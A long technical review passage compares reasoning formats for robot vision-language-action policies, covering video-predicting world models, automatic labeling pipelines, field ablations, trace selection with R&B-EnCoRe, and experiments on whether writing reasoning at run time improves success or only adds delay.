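World action models such as Cosmos3-Nano-Policy extend CoT-VLA's idea from one future image to a video, which they predict jointly with the actions. They generate no text. The hope is that a network trained on enormous amounts of video can already predict how objects move, and needs relatively few robot recordings to learn which commands cause which movements.

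A recent example is the 7-billion-parameter open model in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026). It completed 42.9% of episodes on RoboLab-120, compared with 36.8% for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and 28.0% for π0.5. The models differ in size and training data, so the lead can't be credited to video prediction alone.

Predicting video used to make such models slow. According to Black Forest Labs, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy needs about 4.7 times as much processing per second of robot motion as π0.5. A faster version of FLUX 3 Action, which generates its output in a single step and scores 38.3%, needs 0.015 seconds of computation per second of motion on one data-center GPU, against 0.032 for π0.5. But it plans 2.13 seconds of motion per call, while π0.5 plans one second, so each call takes about 32 milliseconds for both models. FLUX 3 Action needs less computation overall because it is called less often,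 which also means the robot goes longer before it takes new images into account.

Language is still useful alongside video prediction. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy did considerably better on the same benchmark when Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave it written reasoning. Black Forest Labs itself tested FLUX 3 Action with large reasoning models doing the planning.

### What people can still read and change

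A person can read an ECoT trace and notice that the robot has mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver. Fast-ThinkAct reasons in six hidden vectors that people can't read, so it includes a verbalizer meant to translate them into sentences when someone wants to check the reasoning.

The translation is less informative than it seems. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer, a language model, sometimes writes plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They point out that these errors don't affect the robot's actions, because the action model never receives the text. But this also means that a person supervising the robot can't rely on the description, which can be wrong when the robot is working well or sound sensible when the robot is doing something else.

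The training loss doesn't ensure that the text matches what the action model takes from the plan. It rewards vectors from which the verbalizer can recover the teacher's best trace, so the text shows what a good reasoner would probably have written about the scene. The published examples don't show whether the two match, because they come from tests in which the model answers questions about videos and rooms, such as whether a robot has picked up a glass. It is hard to tell whether text drives the action even in policies that write the text first, and here a separate network produces it.

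Fast-ThinkAct also translates vectors into text but has no step that turns edited text back into vectors. If the text names the wrong object, correcting the word therefore has no effect.

Its five path points are a better guide to what the robot will do. Software can draw them on the camera image, and the action model reads stored results from the same tokens that produce the points. But those results come from earlier layers of the network, before the points are produced, so moving a drawn point would not redirect the arm.

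Wu and colleagues plot their policy's thoughts and never translate them into words. In one test, someone threw a pair of socks from the left side of the table to the right while the robot was reaching for them, and the plotted thoughts moved from the pattern typical of a target on the left toward the pattern for one on the right. Such a plot can show that the policy has detected a change. But a person needs to compare it with earlier runs of the same task to interpret it, and the researchers describe similar plots as "diagnostic rather than mechanistic proofs".

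Images and paths avoid most of these difficulties. If CoT-VLA generates a picture of the carrot in the wrong bowl, anyone can see the mistake before the arm moves. The test with real goal images shows that people can also substitute a better picture. MolmoAct lets users steer the robot by editing the path. The draft in ACoT-VLA consists of ordinary robot commands, so software could in principle display it as a movement in space and let a person adjust it.

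An image can still leave out a misunderstanding that a sentence would show. Suppose a user asks for the cup that isn't chipped, and the robot generates an image of its gripper holding the cup on the left. The image shows which cup the robot will take, but not whether the robot looked for the chip or chose the nearer cup.

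## What the reasoning should contain and how training data is labeled with it

Robot demonstrations record what the demonstrator did, but not why. Zawalski and colleagues consider human annotation the gold standard, but BridgeData V2 alone has more than 2.5 million time steps, so they had other AI models write the reasoning afterward. ARC and ERVLA also use reasoning that other models added afterward. A policy trained this way also learns the labeling models' mistakes, so adding a field to the reasoning can harm the policy if the labels are poor, even when the field sounds useful.

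### The original ECoT pipeline

The pipeline first uses Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model, to describe the objects in the scene and their relative positions. An error in this description, such as a missing spoon or a second bowl that isn't there, carries over to every later step that uses it.

Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in free text, then receives the instruction and the description and draws a box around each object it detects. The pipeline keeps a box only if the detector's confidence exceeds 0.3 for the box and 0.2 for the match between the box and the words. These low thresholds catch more objects but also let through wrong names and duplicates. The trained policy may have learned to produce duplicates from these labels, since its trace for the mushroom task listed one wooden table twice.

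Software generates the movement phrase by comparing the robot's current state with its state four time steps later along six dimensions: forward or backward, left or right, up or down, tilt, rotation, and the opening of the gripper. Each dimension can change in either direction or stay the same, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible phrases. Only 54 of these phrases each apply to more than 0.1% of the steps.

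A change has to exceed 0.03 to count. The most common phrase, at 26.9% of steps, is "stop", which covers both a robot at rest and one that moves too slowly to cross the threshold. The final approach to an object is often slow, so some steps are probably labeled "stop" even though the demonstrator was still moving toward the object.

For the gripper's position in the image, two more vision models, OWLv2 and SAM, locate the gripper in the video frames. The robot's own sensors supply its position in space. From these pairs, the software estimates a camera projection, a matrix P that converts a point in space (X, Y, Z) into a pixel (u, v):

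λ · (u, v, 1) = P · (X, Y, Z, 1)

Here λ is a scale factor that depends on the distance from the camera. The fitting method, RANSAC, computes a matrix from each of many small random samples of the pairs and keeps the one that fits the most pairs, so a few wrong detections have little effect. The team fitted a new matrix for every recording because the camera may have moved between recordings. An error in the matrix affects every gripper position in that recording.

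Last, Gemini 1.0 writes the plan, the current subtask for each step, and a short reason for each subtask and movement. Its prompt contains the instruction, one scene description and the list of movement phrases, but no images. Gemini can only infer when the robot reached the cloth from phrases such as "move forward down" and "close gripper". The single description also goes out of date as soon as the robot moves something.

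The prompt calls the policy that produced the movements optimal and states that the robot succeeded, so Gemini has to justify even a demonstrator's hesitations and detours. Gemini is also given the movement and has to supply a reason for it. If the arm moved down, for example, the reason might be that the cup is below. The trained policy instead writes the reason before the movement. In the mushroom task, it wrote that the cup was below the gripper when the cup was in front of it, which is the kind of mistake one would expect from a policy trained on reasons guessed from movements.

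The whole run took seven days. That speed is the main argument for automatic labels.

### The ERVLA corpus

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes a much larger corpus, with 978,743 trajectories, 226.3 million samples and 2,592.5 hours of recordings from five datasets. About 91% of the samples come from one dataset, AgiBot World, which records two-armed robots. To keep it from dominating, the developers draw only about half of their training examples from it.

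Their pipeline fixes several weaknesses of the earlier one. Software first divides each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, the arm pauses, or the robot goes from approaching an object to handling it. A large VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, then takes selected frames and the instruction and writes one goal and one list of subtasks for the whole recording. Every frame is labeled with the same goal and list, so the plan can't change at random from one frame to the next. A misplaced boundary can mislabel a whole stretch of frames.

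The movement descriptions include distances, as in "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", and never run past the end of a subtask. Where the camera's calibration is known, the developers calculate the gripper's pixel position directly:

u = fₓ · X/Z + cₓ and v = f_y · Y/Z + c_y

X, Y and Z are now measured from the camera, and the constants describe the camera's lens and image center. Applying the same formula to the gripper's future positions gives its path across the image, which is another field in the trace.

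Object boxes still come from a detector, LLMDet. Its boxes can jump between nearly identical frames, so the developers label only some frames and leave the field empty when a detection is unreliable. They argue that a missing box does less harm than an inconsistent one.

### Which fields helped

To compare the fields of the trace, the developers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, to write selected fields and then action tokens. This is the older ECoT arrangement; the final ERVLA model has a separate action head. The first row below gives the average success rate on VLABench without reasoning, and the other rows give the change from that baseline in percentage points.

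| Fields in the trace | Trained on VLABench only | Pre-trained on Bridge first | Pre-trained on Bridge, with reasoning dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reason for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement phrase | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path across the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
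| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement phrase and reason | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Subtask, movement phrase and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The two fields that helped on their own both describe what the arm is about to do. A subtask such as "pick up the cup" covers several different movements, so naming it does little to narrow down the next action, while "move left 4 cm" nearly specifies it. The most useful text in this experiment is close to a rough draft of the motion, which ACoT-VLA produces without words.

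Goals, plans and subtasks may still help when combined with a movement description. The subtask, movement phrase and path together did better than the movement phrase or the path alone. When the policy was pre-trained with dropout, these three fields also did about as well as the full trace, so a developer could leave out the rest and save many tokens.

The small negative numbers are weak evidence of harm. Scores on each of the benchmark's five tracks come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 attempts per track and 2,500 in total. If so, the margin of error on a difference is about two points, which is too large to tell from this table whether goals, plans or subtasks alone lower the score or have no effect.

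The detailed scores are also oddly regular. Before pre-training, the full trace raised success by exactly 8.2 points on each of the five tracks, and the goal field lowered it by exactly 1.2 points on each. With 500 attempts per track, chance alone should make these differences vary by two or three points from track to track. The results need replication before anyone relies on their exact size.

### What noisy labels do

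Including bounding boxes or gripper positions in the reasoning barely hurt performance when the policy trained only on VLABench, but after pre-training on Bridge they lowered it by 6.1 and 5.6 points, respectively. The developers attribute this to label quality. They obtained the VLABench labels by replaying the demonstrations in the simulator, which provides exact positions, while the Bridge labels are estimates from real photographs.

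Suppose the detector puts the left edge of a cup at 396 in one frame and 409 in another, almost identical frame. Nothing in the images explains the difference, but the training loss penalizes the network unless it reproduces both numbers. The network therefore uses capacity to fit noise, and its action tokens depend on coordinates that jump between frames. The developers call this "CoT contamination".

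The losses are relative to a policy that was also pre-trained on Bridge, but without reasoning. That policy gained 6.2 points from the pre-training, while the one with boxes gained only 1.5, from 17.6% to 19.1%. The noisy boxes therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the extra robot data.

Reasoning dropout reduced the losses to 1.0 point for boxes and 0.8 for gripper positions. Because half of the examples have no trace, the network also has to learn to predict the action from the image without the coordinates, so errors in the coordinates affect the action less.

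However, noise can't be the only explanation. In this pipeline, the path also consists of projected gripper positions, so it should have the same projection errors as the current position. Yet it raised success by 1.4 points without dropout. A field seems to help despite some noise if it describes the coming motion. The gripper's current position doesn't, and the network can often infer it from the image anyway.

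### Why more labeled data made the policy worse

The developers then kept all fields and reasoning dropout and added pre-training data one source at a time. Pre-training on Bridge alone raised average success across the VLABench tracks by 0.6 points. With Fractal added, the policy did 0.4 points worse than with no pre-training. That gap grew to 1.1 points with MolmoAct's data and to 3.1 with DROID. Scores on the four LIBERO suites fell by about two points.

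The developers blame the practice of writing a trace before the action. In training, the action tokens follow a trace taken from the labels, but when the robot acts, they follow the trace the network has just written, which may contain mistakes. Longer traces are more likely to contain one. If each token is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a 300-token trace is free of errors only 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. Traces also vary in length and quality between datasets, so each new dataset makes the text before the action less predictable.

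The explanation is plausible, but the experiment lacks an important control, which is the same policy pre-trained on all four datasets without reasoning labels. The recordings come from different robots and cameras, and mixing them might have hurt this small policy even without text. The complete ERVLA model improved steadily as the corpus grew, which suggests that the recordings and labels are useful to a policy that doesn't have to write text before its actions. But ERVLA also produces actions differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text either. The four-source test also left out AgiBot World, the source of most of the corpus.

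### R&B-EnCoRe: keeping the reasoning that predicts the action

Developers chose all of these fields by hand. Stanford AI Lab calls improving on them a chicken-and-egg problem, because judging which reasoning helps requires a good policy, and training a good policy requires good reasoning. Its researchers and their colleagues propose R&B-EnCoRe, a method in which a model sorts its own training data.

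The method starts with ordinary labels for seven fields, nearly the same as ECoT's, counting the explanations of the subtask and the movement as separate fields. It creates several traces for each demonstration by randomly dropping fields, each with a 20% chance in the manipulation experiments. One network then learns two tasks from these traces. In half of the examples, it receives the observation o and the instruction l and learns a distribution p over the trace z and the action a, as a normal reasoning policy would. In the other half, it also receives the demonstrated action and learns a distribution q over traces that explain it.

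Next, the network looks at each demonstration again and uses q to write several candidate traces. Each candidate receives an importance weight:

w(z) = p(z, a | o, l) / q(z | o, l, a) = p(a | z, o, l) · p(z | o, l) / q(z | o, l, a)

The factor p(a | z, o, l) is high if the trace makes the demonstrated action easy to predict. The remaining ratio compares how likely the network is to write the trace before and after it sees the action. This ratio lowers the weight of traces that are easy to write only when the action is already known, since the robot will have to reason before it knows the action.

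The method then picks one of the K candidates at random, in proportion to its weight:

probability of choosing zₖ = w(zₖ) / (w(z₁) + … + w(z_K))

Suppose the demonstrated action has a probability of 0.6 given a candidate trace that mentions the movement, and 0.2 given one that lists every object. If the ratio is the same for both, the method chooses the first trace three times as often. A new policy then trains from scratch on the chosen traces.

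*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* also proves what this selection favors. Let R be a field and d the probability of dropping it. With many candidates and well-trained distributions,

average log-odds of keeping R = log((1 − d)/d) + information benefit of R

The information benefit measures how much closer the network's predicted actions come to the demonstrator's when its traces include the field. Helpful fields become more common and distracting ones rarer.

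#### What it kept

On LIBERO-90, the method favored movement phrases, gripper positions and subtasks. It preferred the short subtask and movement fields to the longer explanations of them. The share of traces with object lists fell from about 80% to 20%. The lowest it could go was about 17%, because the method chooses among eight candidates per demonstration, and the chance that all eight contain the list is 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%.

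The preferred mix differed for a real WidowX arm, particularly for object lists and explanations. For walking and wheeled robots, the method favored descriptions of what the terrain allows, such as whether the robot can cross a step.

The researchers also added a deliberately useless field to the navigation data, a subjective description of the weather. The filter kept it in about 37% of the traces, less often than any other field. But each field had started in half of the traces, so the filter removed only some of this irrelevant text.

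#### What it achieved

The clearest result on LIBERO-90 comes from a test in which the reasoning traces listed only objects. A 1-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 75.9% of attempts without reasoning, 76.1% when its traces listed every object in the scene, and 80.3% when they listed the objects that R&B-EnCoRe selected. Each policy made 1,800 attempts, so the margin of error on a difference between two policies is a little under three percentage points. The object labels were exact, so a full list can fail to help even without label noise.

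With all seven fields available, the refined traces scored 79.5% and the full traces 78.6%. That difference could easily be chance, but the refined traces were half as long, with 129 tokens instead of 257.

The gain was larger on the real WidowX arm. The researchers ran four policies on nine tasks with 13 attempts each, and had them act without writing any text. The published percentages imply the following totals:

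| Reasoning in the training data | Successes in 117 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 62 (53%) |
| All seven fields | 74 (63%) |
| Random selection of fields | 72 (62%) |
| R&B-EnCoRe's selection | 94 (80%) |

The 17-point lead over the full traces is larger than the margin of error of about 11 points and came mostly from tasks with unfamiliar objects. The comparison is slightly uneven because the policy with all seven fields had been trained only on examples with reasoning and needed extra training to act without text.

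The paper's headline figure, a 28% gain in manipulation success, appears to be relative. It matches a smaller comparison with the text switched on, in which the refined policy succeeded in 23 of 26 attempts and the policy with full traces succeeded in 18. With so few attempts, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

On a test of navigation in photographs, using the refined traces instead of the full ones raised the score from 19.6 to 39.4, where 100 means a perfect match with an expert's path. In a driving test, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.38% to 0.30%.

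### Predicting the action or explaining it

R&B-EnCoRe tended to remove explanations on LIBERO-90, but ARC reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and explanations make up most of its traces.

ARC and ERVLA also label their data differently. ARC's project page, *A Reasoning Recipe for Robot Foundation Models*, describes a pipeline that gathers context from the whole episode, checks the state of the scene and writes reasoning traces for selected frames. It produced about 1.2 million traces for 75,000 DROID episodes, or roughly 16 per episode. ERVLA's corpus contains 15.1 million samples from nearly the same number of DROID episodes.

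R&B-EnCoRe removed a different kind of explanation. AI models had written these explanations to justify a subtask or movement that the trace also stated, so they often repeated it at greater length. An ARC trace adds the likely consequence of a mistake and something to avoid. In the marker-and-pot example, "move left" might predict the next action well, but only the explanation includes the warning against releasing the marker early.

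R&B-EnCoRe's criterion may also undervalue such warnings, because it rewards text that predicts what the demonstrator did, and skilled demonstrators rarely get into the situations where warnings matter most. However, R&B-EnCoRe's policies have to generate their own traces, while ARC uses a 35-billion-parameter VLM to generate them. A small policy may do better with a short trace that it can generate accurately.

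The ERVLA field tests are compatible with both results. Giving the reason for the subtask did not help by itself, but adding it to the movement phrase raised the score by 1.1 points. An explanation and a concrete action also complemented each other in the ARC experiments, although ERVLA's 1.1-point gain is too small to be independent confirmation.

### Do boxes and subtasks help?

The ECoT and ERVLA results seem to conflict. In ECoT's tests on the WidowX arm, reasoning only about subtasks raised success by 4 points in the familiar camera view and 18 in the unfamiliar one, and the full trace with boxes added another 16 to 18 points. In ERVLA's tests on VLABench, subtasks and boxes by themselves either did not help or slightly hurt performance.

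The findings on subtasks disagree only because of the 18-point gain, which appeared when the camera had moved. Neither the 4-point gain nor the 0.6-point loss is distinguishable from zero. The VLABench tracks vary the objects, instructions and textures but not the viewpoint, so the ERVLA test did not reproduce the condition in which subtasks had helped most.

The evidence that boxes help is indirect, because Zawalski and colleagues added them to the subtasks together with movement phrases and gripper positions. The ERVLA and R&B-EnCoRe results both suggest that the movement phrases account for much of the improvement. Boxes may still matter on the WidowX tasks, some of which specified the left, right or middle container. The LIBERO-90 test could reconcile these findings, because listing selected objects helped there but listing every object, as the original ECoT format does, did not.

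The benefit of reasoning traces also depends on the underlying VLM. ERVLA's developers trained nine VLMs on VLABench with and without full traces. Averaged over the five tracks, the traces lowered the score of the weakest VLM, PaliGemma-2-3B, from 19.5% to 14.0% and raised the score of the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 18.0% to 30.0%. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 3.8 points here, compared with 8.2 in the field tests, so the benefit depends on the training recipe even for one VLM on one benchmark. The 2024 policy used an older language model, Llama 2, and predicted one action at a time instead of a chunk of ten. A ranking of fields from one of these setups may not hold in the other, and neither team tested the fields one by one on a real robot.

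## Whether generating reasoning at run time raises success

A policy that writes out its reasoning may outperform a plain one because the text improves its next action, because training on reasoning traces improved the policy itself, or both. Generating the text at run time is justified only if the text itself helps, and many published comparisons can't separate the two effects.

### Three comparisons that measure different things

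The most common comparison sets a policy that trained on traces and writes them as it acts against one that never saw a trace. The gap combines both effects:

total gain = gain from training on traces + gain from writing them at run time

To separate the effect of generating reasoning at run time from the effect of training on it, researchers can run the trained policy with text generation turned off. When Chen and colleagues did this on the WidowX arm, ECoT lost about 17 points of its 27-point lead over a plain VLA. ERVLA's ablations measure only the gain from training.

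An on-off test compares a policy's success with and without generated reasoning, using the same network weights. The test is fair only if the policy has practiced acting without reasoning text, for instance through reasoning dropout. A policy that has always seen this text before acting may fail without it because the situation is unfamiliar, which would make the text look more useful than it is.

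Researchers can also change the order, so that the policy outputs its action and explains it afterward. With o, l, z and a as before, the two orders are:

reasoning first: p(z | o, l) · p(a | z, o, l)

action first: p(a | o, l) · p(z | a, o, l)

If a policy outputs its action before its reasoning, the reasoning cannot influence that action, so any advantage over a policy trained without reasoning must come from training. But if researchers train a separate policy for each order, the difference between the two policies reflects their training as well as the effect of generating the reasoning first.

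Comparisons between separately developed systems can't isolate any of these effects, because the systems differ in much besides reasoning. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) describes a policy that can zoom in on part of the camera image while it reasons. The policy outperformed OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't reason, on all four LIBERO suites, by 3.7 to 10.4 percentage points. On simulated WidowX tasks in *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026), however, π0 succeeded in 53.1% of attempts without reasoning, while ThinkAct succeeded in 43.8% with reasoning in text.

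### Reasoning before or after a driving decision

The most detailed study of whether reasoning should come before or after the decision comes from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the usual order, which they call "think-then-act", with the reverse, "decide-then-explain", mainly on two driving tasks. In the navigation task, a car in an underground garage must choose a direction, for example to reach the exit or the elevator hall. In the path task, it must predict five points on the way to a target, such as a parked silver SUV. The test sets contained about 5,000 and 16,000 examples.

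The researchers started from three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their earlier training. The weakest had only learned to connect images with language. The second had also trained on general driving and image-understanding data, and the third had trained on all of this plus traffic signs and road markings. The researchers then trained each version on the driving tasks, once with reasoning traces and once without. The F1 score in the table combines how often the model's decisions are correct with how many of the correct decisions it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The path error is the average distance from the recorded path.

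| Earlier training | Navigation F1, no reasoning | Navigation F1, reasoning first | Path error, no reasoning | Path error, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting images with language | 63.73 | 68.89 | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| General driving added | 70.40 | 69.13 | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Signs and markings added | 73.49 | 72.14 | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

Reasoning raised the weakest model's F1 by 5.2 points and lowered the other two models' scores by about 1.3 points each. The gain for the weakest model is too large to be due to chance. The losses are small, but they appear in both stronger models and on both tasks. On the path task, the model that did best without reasoning lost the most when reasoning was added. Lin and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps a model whose visual representations are still weak, but becomes a bottleneck once the model can get what it needs directly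 from the image.

#### Better traces

Better traces reversed the loss. A large multimodal model had written the original traces by describing each scene freely. They mentioned an average of 4.2 things irrelevant to the task, and 85% included generic safety advice. For the new ones, a set of rules derived the decision from a map of the relevant signs, and the model then put that logic into words. The new traces were about 42% shorter and contained almost nothing irrelevant.

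With the improved, shorter reasoning traces, the strongest navigation model reached an F1 of 73.85, slightly above the 73.49 it scored without reasoning. Its path error fell to 1.74 meters. The improved traces also contained expert knowledge that the originals lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the shorter text.

#### Wrong traces

Lin and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning trace just before the model answered, leaving the image and the weights unchanged. For the navigation task, the replacement always described a right-turn exit and concluded that the car should turn right, whatever the camera showed. F1 fell from 72.14 to 11.84. In another version, they kept the model's description of the scene but reversed words such as "left" and "right", and F1 fell to 16.80.

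They argue that the second result rules out simple word matching and shows that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning. However, they also reversed the words in the sentence that states the decision, so a model that just copied this sentence into its answer would have failed in the same way.

The path task was much less sensitive to wrong traces. The average error rose from 1.83 meters to 2.00 with a fixed, mismatched trace and to 1.88 with reversed directions, although some path traces contained no direction words to reverse. A trace may include an instruction to steer right, but it doesn't list the five points, so the model still has to work them out from the image. A robot arm's motor commands are more like these points than like "turn right", so a wrong trace might harm an arm's performance less than it harmed navigation.

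The test shows that reasoning at run time carries a risk for turn decisions. A model that follows its written conclusions this closely can hardly make decisions more accurate than those conclusions.

#### Changing the order

The next experiment used the strongest navigation model and the original traces. The researchers trained one version on an equal mix of both orders so that they could switch the order without changing the weights.

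| Order in training | Order at run time | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | No reasoning | 73.49 | 1.82 m |
| Reasoning first | Reasoning first | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| Action first | Action first | 74.50 | 1.80 m |
| Both | Reasoning first | 71.71 | 1.87 m |
| Both | Action first | 74.04 | 1.83 m |

The action-first model scored 1.0 point higher than the model without reasoning, although its text could not affect its decisions. This suggests a small benefit from training on traces. The model trained on both orders gives a more direct test of reasoning at run time, because the same weights can be used in either order. It scored 2.3 points higher when it answered first, which in effect turns its reasoning off. The abstract also mentions a test in which a model trained only on the reasoning-first order answers first, but the paper gives no result for it.

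To see what the decisions depended on, Lin and colleagues replaced the camera image with a black frame and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

contribution of the image = log p(correct answer | real image) − log p(correct answer | black frame)

On the navigation task, this was 0.25 when the model reasoned first, meaning that the real image typically made the correct answer about 1.3 times as probable. It was 1.27, a factor of about 3.6, when the action came first. The trace's contribution, measured similarly by replacing it with meaningless filler, was 1.81 for turn decisions (a factor of about 6) but only 0.09 for paths (a factor of 1.1). When the model reasoned first, its final step on the navigation task relied mostly on the text, though it may already have used the image to write the trace.

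#### The same test on a robot benchmark

The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenVLA on LIBERO-90, using 3,917 demonstrations and the reasoning labels from Chen and colleagues' experiments. Success was 67.1% with reasoning before the action and 69.2% with the action first. They report 62.0% for OpenVLA without reasoning, but that figure comes from another group's work, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

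Each policy made ten attempts at each of the 90 tasks, so the margin of error on the difference between two policies is about four points. The 2.1-point advantage of acting first could therefore be due to chance. The researchers also excluded attempts in which the robot never moved, which would favor a policy that froze more often.

The reasoning-first policy did better than the plain one in this experiment, so the reversal for stronger models did not appear, but the researchers tested only one base model. Their evidence that written reasoning harms capable models comes entirely from short driving tasks, and most of it relies on private data that others can't use to repeat the test.

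### Switching reasoning off in π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5

The π0.5 experiments tested separately the gain from training on subtasks and the gain from generating them at run time. The full model did best. The second-best version had also trained on subtasks but generated none at run time, so a request such as "clean the bedroom" went straight to the low-level step. Another version, trained without subtask data, did significantly worse.

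Black and colleagues conclude that writing the subtask at run time helps, but that much of the benefit comes from having subtasks in the training data. The version trained without that data had its largest drops in performance on putting an item in a drawer and putting dishes in the sink.

The researchers published these scores as a chart without exact values, so we can't tell how many points writing subtasks added. Each version made about 40 attempts. If these had been scored only as successes or failures, the margin of error on the difference between two versions could be as large as 22 points. Partial credit probably makes the margin smaller, but a modest benefit would still be hard to detect.

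Google DeepMind found a larger benefit. Its technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), describes reasoning traces that combine the next step with a movement, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball by moving the left arm forward. The team tested the VLA with and without thinking on 31 multi-step tasks, using three types of robot. It alternated the two settings on the same robot, so gradual changes in the equipment should not favor either one.

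Some tasks specified a sequence, such as opening the middle drawer, then the left, then the right. Others gave only a goal, such as sorting snacks into containers by color. Robots received partial credit, such as 0.6 points out of 1 for opening the first two drawers in the correct order. The team says thinking produced a "sizable improvement" in these scores, but it, too, published the results only as charts.

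The team's explanation is that thinking divides a hard translation into two easier ones. The model first turns a long instruction into a short step, using what it learned as a vision-language model, and then turns that step into motion. The traces also changed with the situation. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, the next trace was an instruction to pick it up with the left hand.

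This is good evidence that run-time text can help with long tasks. However, the team did not report the same test on short tasks or compare the model with one trained without traces. They also did not report how much the model was trained to act without generating text first. If it had little such training, switching the text off would have put it at an unfair disadvantage.

#### General models that think before acting

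Tests of general vision-language models suggest that whether reasoning before acting helps depends on the task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, chose actions for an agent with or without thinking first. Thinking improved their results on perception and planning but lowered success on tasks that require precision, such as alignment and navigation. Both models are general-purpose, so policies trained for robot control may behave differently.

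Google DeepMind found similarly mixed results for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner. Thinking raised its scores on 13 of 15 benchmarks of visual and spatial understanding, and its average from 56.7 to 62.8. But thinking lowered its accuracy from 76.5% to 70.9% when it had to point to the part of an object that matters for an action, such as a handle. These benchmarks measure answers about images, not success in moving a robot.

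### What might explain the split

A simple calculation shows why text can help one policy and hurt another. Let q be the share of traces that are correct, s the success rate after a correct trace, and f the success rate after a wrong one. Then

success with text = q · s + (1 − q) · f

Whether generating reasoning at run time raises success depends on how reliably the policy can reason compared with how reliably it can act directly. For example, if 80% of the reasoning traces are correct, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time after a correct trace and 10% of the time after a wrong one, its overall success rate is 74%. Generating the reasoning then helps if the policy would succeed in only 60% of attempts without it, and hurts if it would succeed in 80%.

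Task variety affects the second of these abilities. Chen and colleagues used task variety to explain why text mattered on the WidowX arm but hardly at all on LIBERO-90, and this explanation fits most of the other results. The navigation task in the driving study has only four kinds of goal. π0.5 was tested on four chores that were in its training data, with only the rooms and objects being new. Google DeepMind's tests, by contrast, combined tasks into longer instructions, which were probably less familiar as a whole. However, none of these studies varied only the number of tasks.

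Task length alone is a weaker explanation. The WidowX tasks were short, and text still made a large difference. The chores given to π0.5 could take several minutes, yet the version that wrote no subtasks came second. A long task may need written reasoning mainly when its sequence of steps is new to the robot or something goes wrong.

In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, full traces hurt the weakest VLM and helped the strongest, the reverse of the driving result. However, the models in the two studies were stronger in different ways. The stronger driving models had more training in driving, which improved their direct decisions, whereas the stronger VLMs were better general models, which may have helped them write accurate traces. Both results are compatible with the calculation above, although the VLM comparison also includes any benefit from training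 on traces.

Trace quality probably matters in every setting. The improved driving traces support this, as does a Google DeepMind test that changed only the planner. On eight long tasks, planning failures fell from 25.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 9% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. With the better planner, progress scores were often near 80%, while the VLA using its own thinking reached at most 44%. Good traces can also help when used only in training, as the WidowX trials in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* showed.

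Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that its written reasoning will help, though. Lin and colleagues asked two general 7-billion-parameter models questions about videos and changed only whether the prompt requested the reasoning or the answer first. Both models scored 1.1 to 4.1 points higher on all three benchmarks when they answered first. One of them, Video-R1, had received special training in multi-step reasoning about videos.

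The role of the action head is the least certain. The driving models and the ECoT policy generate text and actions in one sequence, while π0.5 uses a separate head for motion. If such a head relies mostly on the image, as the attention weights in the ARC study suggested, switching the text off should make little difference. But the driving model's text had a large effect on its turns and almost none on its path points, even though the same network produced both. How fully the text specifies the action may matter more than which module produces the action. ARC's large gains show that text can help a policy with a separate head, at least when developers train the head to use the text and a larger model writes it.

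### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train two policies on the same recordings for the same number of steps, one without reasoning traces and one with reasoning dropout. Researchers would test the second policy with and without generating reasoning at run time, on familiar and new instructions and on short and long tasks. They would repeat this with a weaker and a stronger VLM, with action tokens and with a separate action head, and with several random seeds.

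Researchers should also test the policy with correct reasoning traces written by people. If these raise success and the policy's own traces don't, the problem is the quality of its reasoning. If even correct traces make no difference, either the policy doesn't use the text or it can already act well without it. Deliberately wrong traces would show which, because they should lower success only if the policy uses the text.

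Such a test would need about 1,600 independent trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gain near 50% success, or somewhat fewer with matched starting positions. That many trials would be practical in a simulator such as RoboLab, and a smaller set on a real arm could check the largest effects. If task variety is the main cause, the text should help with new instructions and make little difference with familiar ones, whichever VLM or action head the policy uses.

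## How much delay reasoning adds and how it is reduced

Written reasoning makes the robot wait, even where it raises success. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token the graphics processor (GPU) has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. Reading existing text is much faster because the network can process all of its tokens in a single pass, so reading 300 tokens may take little longer than reading ten.

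*In-Context VLA* (2026) reports the time per decision on a single A100 GPU. A policy that acted directly took 73 milliseconds, and one that first wrote about 256 tokens of reasoning took 359. When other software supplied evidence about the scene in the prompt, the policy took 78 milliseconds. The extra 5 milliseconds presumably cover reading the evidence but not producing it.

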